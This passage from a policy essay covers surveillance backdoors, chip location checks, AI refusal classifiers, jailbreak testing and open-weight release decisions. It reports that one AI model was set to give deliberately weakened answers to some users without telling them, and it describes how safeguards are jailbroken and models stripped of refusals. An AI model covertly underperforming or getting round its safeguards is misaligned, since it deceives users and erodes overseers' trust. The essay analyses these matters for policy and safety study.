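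Nobody outside the NSA has shown that the agency kept d, but documents leaked by Edward Snowden strengthened the suspicion, and NIST advised against using Dual_EC in September 2013. By then RSA, whose head had compared key recovery to handing over people's lives, had made Dual_EC the default in a widely used programming toolkit, reportedly under a $10 million contract with the NSA. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. The same standard included three better methods, so the weakness could spread only through developers who accepted the default or trusted whoever had set it.

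The networking company Juniper used Dual_EC in its NetScreen firewalls, with its own value of Q. A second generator was supposed to scramble the output, but a programming error prevented this. In 2012 an intruder changed Q in Juniper's source code. Anyone who knew the matching d could then decrypt private-network traffic passing through the firewalls just by recording it. In December 2015, more than three years later, Juniper announced it had found unauthorised code.

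The intruder only had to replace one constant, without designing a backdoor or getting a large program past Juniper's engineers, because the rest of the mechanism was already there. Clipper's escrow agents, by contrast, knew which keys existed and who was supposed to hold them.

### EncroChat and ANOM

For several years, some criminals who avoided ordinary phones switched to products that made them easier to catch, even though switching would be expected to help them evade police access.

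EncroChat sold modified phones with encrypted messaging and a code that wiped the device, for about £1,500 per six-month contract. The network had about 60,000 users. French police found its servers in France and worked with Dutch police to put software on the phones. The software copied messages from April 2020 until June 2020, when the company warned its users. By June 2023 the operation had led to 6,558 arrests worldwide, according to Europol, the EU's police agency.

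ANOM went further, because the FBI ran it. After American authorities shut down another encrypted phone company, Phantom Secure, in 2018, a developer who had sold its phones offered the FBI a new product. Each message secretly carried the means for investigators to decrypt it, and the system sent them a copy. After police shut down a bigger rival, Sky ECC, in March 2021, ANOM's active users roughly tripled to about 9,000. By the time the operation ended that June, police had distributed about 12,000 devices through unwitting criminal resellers, collected 27 million messages and made more than 800 arrests.

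The customers moved to what they thought was a substitute without government access, which gathered them in a small network where an expensive contract was itself a reason for suspicion. Someone using WhatsApp, by contrast, is hidden among billions of ordinary users, and police can't justify copying everybody's messages to find that person.

This kind of displacement probably won't keep helping police as much. The operations worked because users didn't know about them, and after each one was announced, the next group of criminals was warier of specialist phones. The free mainstream apps are also better than anything EncroChat sold, and the recent jump in unreadable American wiretaps suggests that many suspects now use these apps.

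### Orders to Apple and the European debate

Governments have recently demanded access to products that people already use. In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to files that customers anywhere in the world had stored with Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that leaves Apple without a key to decrypt them. The *Washington Post* reported the order within weeks. On 21 February Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain rather than weaken it.

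The US government objected, and in August its director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to back down. The *Financial Times* then reported that Britain had issued a new order in September, limited to British users' data. In October, Apple was still withholding the setting in Britain.

iPhone owners cannot easily move years of photographs and messages to another company, so Apple looks like a supplier that could carry a built-in control. But a supplier can leave too. By withdrawing the setting from new British users, Apple kept it intact everywhere else. That left those users with Apple's ordinary storage, in which the company can read most backups and hand them over. The government got part of what it wanted, at a cost to people who had wanted protection from thieves, while a determined criminal could simply keep backups off Apple's servers.

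In the European Union, the main dispute has been over a 2022 proposal to let authorities order messaging services to search for child sexual abuse material. An end-to-end encrypted service could comply only by scanning messages on the user's phone before encrypting them. Supporters argued that abusers would otherwise be safe on the services that children use. Signal, a non-profit messaging service, said it would leave the market rather than build such a system. Denmark, which was chairing the talks between governments, dropped compulsory scanning in October 2025 after Germany refused to support it. In November the governments agreed on a version that left scanning voluntary, and they then had to negotiate it with the European Parliament.

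### The Chip Security Act

The systems that kept their users had few suppliers, had no ready substitute, or hid the government's access. CALEA had few suppliers and no ready substitute for as long as people relied on ordinary phone calls. Crypto AG, Dual_EC and the police operations depended on secrecy. Clipper had none of these advantages. A bill now before the US Congress would put a different control into the advanced chips that train and run AI models, which have very few suppliers.

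The US restricts sales of these chips to China, but smugglers get around the restrictions. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill of that name, cites an estimate that 140,000 chips reached China illegally in 2024. Eight House members introduced the bill in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). It would require a way to verify where exported chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options: inspections of the buyer's site, company statements, and signals from the chip itself.

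The signal method measures how long a chip takes to respond to a message from a computer in a known place. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that responds within one millisecond must be less than about 150 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the response but can't make it arrive sooner. CAIS Action Fund puts the precision at about 50 miles. Strictly proving that a chip is within that distance requires a response in roughly half a millisecond, which means having trusted computers near every large data centre.

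Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, attacked proposals for built-in controls in August 2025. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* called Clipper a policy and technical failure and argued that a kill switch would likewise give attackers a single point to target. The company had to reassure both Chinese customers and American lawmakers. Chinese regulators had summoned its executives a week earlier over possible tracking functions in one of its chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

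The Clipper comparison better fits the proposal that came before the bill. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported that Representative Bill Foster planned to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, which would have been a kill switch. The bill's text rules out requiring one. Nvidia was also imprecise about what went wrong with Clipper. The flaw Blaze found let users evade government access, but it did not let outsiders read anyone's calls. The equivalent flaw in a tracked chip would be a way to fake its location.

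The bill's supporters at CAIS Action Fund reply that location checks differ from Clipper in three ways: they need no new hardware, they cannot read what a chip is computing, and companies run them openly, telling the government only when they find credible signs of diversion or tampering. The second difference matters most, because a leaked location record exposes roughly where a data centre is, whereas a stolen Clipper key exposed conversations. But attackers can probe any software that answers outside requests, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* makes that its main objection to the bill.

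The point about hardware is weaker than it looks. Clipper was built as a chip because users can change software, and a smuggler who owns a tracked chip has a strong reason to change its software. CAIS Action Fund describes the software as controlled by the chip's owner, and quotes Nvidia's remark that user-controlled software features are not backdoors. Nvidia was describing "optional" features, but the quotation omits that word, and the bill would make location checks compulsory. The better answer is that if a chip stops responding, its maker has a reason to send an inspector, whereas investigators learned nothing when a Clipper user switched to another phone. This works less well for data centres that are deliberately cut off from the internet, which would rely on inspections or company statements from the start.

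Technical feasibility is no longer much of an obstacle. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the opposite, according to Newsroom America. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the US that specialise in renting out AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying chip locations. The tool already covered more than 100,000 chips.

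In early December 2026 the bill was close to passing but not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it in March, and a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese agent gave it new urgency in November. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group campaigning for AI safety, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65% (Marketplace, 2026, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*).

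If it passes, a location check should be less likely than Clipper to drive buyers to alternatives. Like an immobiliser, it protects the thing the thief wants, and there are few equivalent chips to switch to. CAIS Action Fund notes that China cannot yet make enough to meet world demand. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points to the risk that foreign governments will distrust tracked chips and turn away from American suppliers. That risk would matter more as Chinese production grows.

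Chinese companies can also rent the chips over the internet without moving them. A location check would not detect this, because the chips would still be where their licences allowed. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, partly to stop such rentals. One American reseller told Martin that honest customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now faced more paperwork.

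## Refusals and classifiers inside AI services

Users cannot remove the checks around a served AI model because they run on the provider's computers, whereas a location check must run on a chip that somebody else owns and may want to tamper with. The provider's harder problem is deciding which requests to decline, usually based on little more than their text.

### How a served model declines a request

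Providers combine several safeguards because each one sometimes fails. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, is one of the best-documented examples of this.

Refusal training alone stops most plain requests for harmful help. Anthropic tested it on Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 but lacks the added safeguards. Across 16 policy areas and seven languages, Mythos 5 avoided helping with 97.1% of harmful requests, but it helped with the other 3% or so even though the test involved no jailbreaks. When a simulated user asked for the parts of an online influence campaign one at a time, Mythos 5 declined the later requests because of what they added to the earlier ones.

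Classifiers are meant to catch what refusal training misses. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic builds them. Developers write a "constitution", a set of rules for what content to allow and block, then use an AI model to generate large numbers of examples from it and train the classifiers on them. In the original design, one classifier checked the request and another checked the answer as the model generated it, so the system could stop an answer partway through. If the rules change, developers can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

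Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards work in two stages. A small detector called a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. If the probe flags something, a separate classifier examines the conversation, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block it.

In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request to Fable 5 goes to a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch), and the user sees a notice about the switch. Companies that connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns.

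Some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic, including business customers' data, for 30 days for later review. An earlier Anthropic safeguards report also lists a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, and a rapid-response process for dealing with them.

### The safety margin

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
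|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a system to test its security; writing code that exploits a flaw | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
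| Benign | Debugging; installing security updates; analysing logs | Allow |

The third row is mostly the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose. With a wide margin, someone who gets slightly past the classifiers still reaches only low-risk material. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much wider than in any earlier launch.

Anthropic also classifies some requests by whether Fable 5 would add capability beyond that of other widely available models. It tries to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that those models cannot find, but sees a benefit in letting it find and fix the rest. Anthropic therefore has to move the boundary as other companies' models improve.

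Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked, including everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier. In August the company rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug development.

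The wide margin got the model to programmers and office workers sooner, but made it less useful to biologists and security teams. Falling back to Opus 4.8 disrupts their work less than a refusal would, because Opus 4.8 could do much of the same work. It still leaves the people with the most specialised work using the weaker model.

### Why most blocks are mistaken

Even an accurate classifier makes mostly mistaken blocks when misuse is rare. Suppose a provider receives a million requests and 1 in 10,000 is harmful, which makes 100 harmful requests. The classifier catches 95 of them. The rest of the result depends on its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless requests it blocks:

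| False-alarm rate | Harmless requests blocked | Share of all blocks that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 91% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 51% |

The misuse rate here is invented, but the pattern holds whenever harmless requests greatly outnumber harmful ones. Catching all 100 harmful requests instead of 95 would barely change the last column.

A single block is therefore weak evidence against a user. If a provider banned everyone who triggered a classifier once, it would mostly ban honest customers. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Unless misuse is far more common than people suppose, most of those sessions belonged to people doing ordinary work. Some of these people are also charged for requests that were wrongly blocked, because Anthropic bills for certain blocked requests, even when the model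 has not begun to answer, to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive.

### What developers' tests found

The best public measurements of classifiers are in *Constitutional Classifiers++* by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), who all worked at Anthropic. They paid people to attack successive designs using eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a method as a serious bypass if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

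| Design | Attempts | Serious bypasses | Real traffic refused | Classifier computing cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
| A probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

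Sharma and colleagues reported that their classifiers refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to the computing required. If the first design in the table had a similar overhead, the last one adds less than 1%. The last design needs little extra computing because its probe reuses numbers the model has already computed and sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the more compute-intensive classifier.

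The improvement in security is less certain. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four serious bypasses. Even if the new design were no better, testers would find one or none by chance about one time in nine. The designs also protected different models, and the team changed the questions and the payments.

It is encouraging that nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the last design in more than 1,700 hours of work. However, nobody in the programme had found one for the third design either, and experts working outside it later did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

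Even with a low refusal rate, most refusals can be mistaken when misuse is rare. At a rate of 0.05%, the last design would refuse 500 requests in a million. If 100 of the million were harmful and it caught every one, the other 400 refusals would be mistaken.

Getting past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues tested two kinds of bypass on difficult science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. A jailbroken model may therefore be a poor substitute for an unrestricted one, though the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

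Anthropic's tests of Fable 5 itself focused on cyberattacks. An automated attacker, which could start again whenever it was blocked, got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of mostly simple tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7. In a public bug bounty, about 100,000 attempts produced two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task, and no universal one.

The bounty was easier to withstand than a real attack. Participants worked on Opus 4.8, with safeguards very similar to those on Fable 5, rather than on Fable 5 itself. They could not automate their attempts on a large scale or return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. A criminal with a paid account might be able to do both.

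### How long experts need

Tests from outside the company are a useful check on these results. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested leading models since 2023. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its experts found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. They needed 10 minutes to get one model to answer questions about biological misuse, but more than seven hours for another model released six months later.

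That progress was uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's team of testers, reported that jailbreaks took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were not much harder to jailbreak. Capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack, and the institute concluded that robustness depended mostly on how much work a company had put into its defences.

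By 2026 companies were also defending against cyber misuse. The Decoder reported that the institute's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reported that jailbreaking OpenAI's newest chatbot took about six hours.

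The testers could get Fable 5 to answer single questions about cyberattacks within a few hours. After roughly two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but not to complete long tasks reliably. The institute warned against using these times to rank Fable 5 against other models, because the testing was short and the methods were new to such long tasks.

These experts had far more practice than most people who would misuse a model, and the institute expects a novice to need far longer. In the formula for harm prevented, the share of attempts blocked could be close to 100% for casual users and much lower for a skilled team with a week to work. Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand only several days of continuous attack by top experts. However, a novice does not need an expert's skill if the expert publishes the method, so protection against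 novices depends heavily on how quickly the provider notices the method and blocks it.

The institute's main argument for safeguards is that strong protection on the most capable models gives defenders time to prepare before dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available. The National Research Council committee had similarly wanted to give intelligence agencies more time. With AI safeguards, though, outsiders can see at least some of what defenders do with that time, such as the software flaws they repair.

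### A scale for jailbreaks

A jailbreak that produces a working attack on a power grid is much more serious than one that gets a model to explain an old software flaw, but companies and governments had no agreed way to express the difference. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four points:

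- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the method into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the method.

The total gives a provisional level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level, for example if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but they cannot lower it.

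Capability gain matters most, because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is rated level 0 without further assessment. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

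The scale therefore applies the idea of added capability to individual failures. This is a sensible way to decide what to fix first, but the score depends heavily on which other tools count as available. A developer has an interest in pointing to a rival's model that can do the same thing, so the score would be more convincing if someone else made that comparison.

### Limits that users could not see

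Fable 5 launched with one hidden safeguard. When it detected certain work on building leading AI models, such as designing the systems that train them, the model gave a deliberately weaker answer without telling the user. Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers who might not have comparable safeguards. It disclosed the practice in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

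Researchers found the paragraph within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported criticism from both Anthropic's regular critics and AI safety experts who usually agreed with the company. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. By the next day Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible by openly sending flagged requests to Opus 4.8.

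Anthropic had a practical reason for hiding the safeguard. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower and produce fewer false alarms. Secrecy also discourages users from switching to other products, as it did with Crypto AG's customers.

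The 0.03% estimate leaves out most of the harm. Anyone who got a poor answer about AI development could no longer tell whether it was a mistake or had been deliberately weakened. A researcher might have dropped a good idea because Fable 5's deliberately weak version of it failed. A user who sees a block at least knows to try something else. There are no public figures on how many customers left or trusted Anthropic less, so the evidence of lost trust is the reaction and the speed of the apology.

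Willison would have preferred Anthropic to stop restricting this kind of work altogether, rather than just make the safeguard visible. Visible safeguards also make a model harder for outsiders to assess. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that several independent testing organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. Some testers also withheld confidential questions because Anthropic would keep them for 30 days.

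### Easier to repair, harder to specify

The provider of an AI service can change its safeguards for everyone at once, which is a large advantage over the encryption controls of the 1990s. NIST could not fit a longer checksum in Clipper's access field, and export-grade encryption stayed on web servers for 15 years after the rules changed. When a bypass report led the government to restrict Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic took less than three weeks to train a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also produced more false alarms during routine programming. A developer cannot make this kind of repair to a model that people have already downloaded.

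The disadvantage of a classifier is that it has no simple standard to meet. The State Department could check a 40-bit product with a test calculation, without asking what the buyer would do with it. An AI safeguard has to estimate the user's purpose from the request, even when lawful and criminal work look alike. For example, researchers making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Testing a company's defences is legal with the company's consent but may be a crime otherwise.

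More training will make classifiers better at recognising dangerous subjects and disguised requests, but it cannot give them facts that are missing from the conversation. People can also lie about who they are and what they have permission to do. For the later models Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic has therefore begun to consider signs of an account's trustworthiness as well as the content of the request.

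## Deciding whether to release model weights

A provider can retrain a classifier, consider an account's history, monitor use or withdraw the model only while the model stays on the provider's own computers. The provider loses these abilities when it publishes the weights.

### What publication changes

Anyone with a copy of the weights can also remove the model's refusals with a small amount of training, probably because the original fine-tuning mostly changed the model's behaviour and left its abilities intact, as fine-tuning usually does. Often even this training is unnecessary. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported few refusals from the open-weight models it tested in 2026. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model, sometimes refused, and the testers repeated the request.

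Gomes (2026) objects in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting weights misses the real weakness, because researchers have also removed safeguards from a closed model through its provider's fine-tuning service. Fine-tuning services can be misused this way, but the provider can inspect the training data, ban the customer or shut the service down, while the publisher of an open-weight model can do none of these things.

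Publishing weights also has benefits that a served model can't match. A hospital or a ministry can run the model without sending its data to anyone, and the developer cannot later change the model or take it away. Some safety research needs direct access to the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the example of East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on the phone without a signal. Only 30 countries had public cloud data centres with the chips AI needs, according to a count Gomes cites. For most of the others, a downloaded model is the closest thing to having their own. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recommends open-weight models to smaller countries as insurance against a foreign government cutting off a served one.

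### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If refusals are a thin layer over a model's knowledge, a developer could try to keep the model from learning the dangerous part. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without material relevant to biological weapons.

Their filter had two stages. A keyword search passed about 91% of documents without further checks. A small classifier then checked the rest, since a text that mentions pathogens is usually harmless. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search had flagged, more than 8% of the total. The two-stage filter added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

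To test how long the protection lasted, they fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing subject. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text, roughly the amount in a couple of thousand books.

Methods that add resistance after training have done much worse than filtering. Circuit breaking, one of the best, trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material while leaving everything else alone. O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers can consistently undo existing methods within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often far fewer. Filtering outperformed the ones they tested by more than a factor of ten.

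Filtering has a serious gap, though. A filtered model lacks the dangerous facts, but it can still reason about them if someone supplies them, such as through a search tool. Adding circuit breaking reduced this problem, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

The experiment was also small. The models had 6.9 billion weights, while Kimi K3, a Chinese model published in 2026, has 2.8 trillion, about 400 times as many. A much larger model might infer some of the missing knowledge from what remains. The team stopped general training once the unfiltered model could answer 50% of the questions in a multiple-choice biology test, where guessing would score 25%. The test also used harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous ones. The result shows that a model can resist sustained attempts to teach it the missing knowledge, but the experiment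 hasn't yet shown that this would hold for a leading model.

Filtering training data probably suits biology better than cybersecurity. A model can write good software without knowing how to make a virus more transmissible, but its skill at debugging depends largely on knowing how programs fail. The developer also has to decide before training whether to filter. A company that wanted to sell a full model and publish a filtered one would have to train both. American software companies had a similar problem with their domestic and export editions, but training a second model is far more expensive.

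### Testing the worst case

If a developer can't rely on any safeguard to last, it can assume that someone will remove them all and measure how dangerous the model would be without them. OpenAI did this before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, a method that *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* calls malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they used tasks related to creating biological threats and gave the model a web browser. For cybersecurity, they used capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles with a hidden answer to find. The trained models did worse than OpenAI o3, whose weights are not public and which the company had rated below its "High" level of capability in both fields. In biology, gpt-oss might have added slightly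 to what people could already do with other open-weight models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the larger gpt-oss model's level. These results contributed to the decision to release the weights.

This is about as direct a measurement of added capability as a developer can make, and it seems much more informative than testing whether the model refuses. But comparing each release with the open models already available lets small steps add up. If ten developers in turn each publish a model slightly more capable than the last, all ten can pass, and the public ends up with something that none of them would have released in one go. (A fixed limit such as OpenAI's "High" level guards against this, provided that the company sticks to it.)

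The test also measures what attackers can do with current training methods, but the weights remain available permanently. Z.AI, the Chinese developer that helped write the risk framework on open-weight models, published GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 two months later. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that both used the same 700-billion-parameter base model, and that Z.AI attributed all of the improvement to additional training. Another well-funded group with GLM-5.2's weights could in principle have made similar progress without telling anyone, so a worst-case test of GLM-5.2 would have had to anticipate those gains.

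### The UK–US assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. In between, AISI and its American counterpart, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested how well the model could carry out cyberattacks and published the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

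One test was ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack on each. An early milestone is crashing the program, and the most serious is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, which was the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, so its entire score came from partial progress.

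The other test, called The Last Ones, is a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Most capable US closed models | Kimi K3's result as a share of theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the network, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 | 0.60 |
| Complete attacks on the network, in 10 attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 | about 0.15 |
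| Flaws turned into arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average | 0 |

The last column roughly approximates r, the quality of the substitute in the formula for harm prevented. It ranges from 0.6 to zero depending on what is measured. Kimi K3 looks like a fair substitute when measured by average progress, but an attacker who gets halfway through a network may gain nothing. In these tests, Kimi K3 would have been useless to someone who needed a complete attack on a browser.

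Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting any of this work. The US models ran with their system-level safeguards switched off so that testers could measure their full capabilities. If a member of the public had used those models, classifiers would have blocked much of this work, so Kimi K3 might have been more useful to that person despite being less capable.

UK AISI and CAISI called their assessment of Kimi K3 preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone, so it has a wide margin of error. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a path open. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it a way in. Its one success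 in ten attempts is weak evidence of how often it would succeed, since that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed. The two governments had learned roughly what to expect a few days before the release. Such notice is useful to defenders, but the governments had no control over whether Moonshot released the weights.

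### How far behind open models are

The quality of the best open substitute keeps changing, so a more useful figure is how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. For the newest estimate, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the best open-weight models on 3 December and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on a general index of ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

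Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The gap grows by a day every day until somebody releases the weights of a better model, so estimates made just after a major release are smaller than those made just before one. Averages avoid this problem, and Epoch AI, a research group, found that the gap averaged four months between January and May 2026. Mozilla estimated about 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks each kind of model can handle, measured by how long they take a person.

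The gap between open-weight and closed models seems to be somewhat longer for cyberattacks. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a data analysis that Epoch AI published in October, Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 is six or seven months behind closed models. In July, AISI had estimated a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so the October figure doesn't show that the gap widened after July. CAISI, however, found that GLM-5.2 was less far behind in cybersecurity (about four months) than overall (six months).

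All of these figures compare products that the public can use. Companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the gap between the leading laboratories' capabilities and those of downloadable models is larger than these figures indicate. The public comparison is still the relevant one for someone choosing between products.

The substitutes are also cheap. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt at The Last Ones would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

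GLM-5.3 is the clearest case of an open-weight model catching up with a model that a company had deliberately held back. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it could build complete cyberattacks by itself. In August, Z.AI delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls because it considered the model so capable at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The extra work doesn't seem to have helped much. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI and has an interest in the comparison, but the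 finding fits with what AISI and CAISI had seen in earlier open models.

Outside tests also confirm that GLM-5.3 is capable. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the model security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. GLM-5.3 identified the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. If a victim loaded a web page, the attacker could read their files and steal their saved passwords. This was a controlled experiment, but an ordinary criminal could afford the attacks. Kimi K3, a few weeks older, had not completed any attack on Chrome's V8, though the tasks were different and starting from a published fix makes an attack easier.

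### The 2025 rule for unpublished weights

The US government has tried once to write a general export rule for model weights, and that rule did not cover published weights. The Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, issued in January 2025, dealt mainly with chips. It would also have required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and close allies. Performing that many operations would take nearly four months on 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second.

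Published weights needed no licence, however large the model. The weights of a closed model also needed none if it was less powerful than the best published model, because there was no point in licensing something if people could download its equal. The controlled category would therefore have shrunk as open models improved. This was an unusually clear application of foreign availability, which officials had been free to ignore when they licensed encryption.

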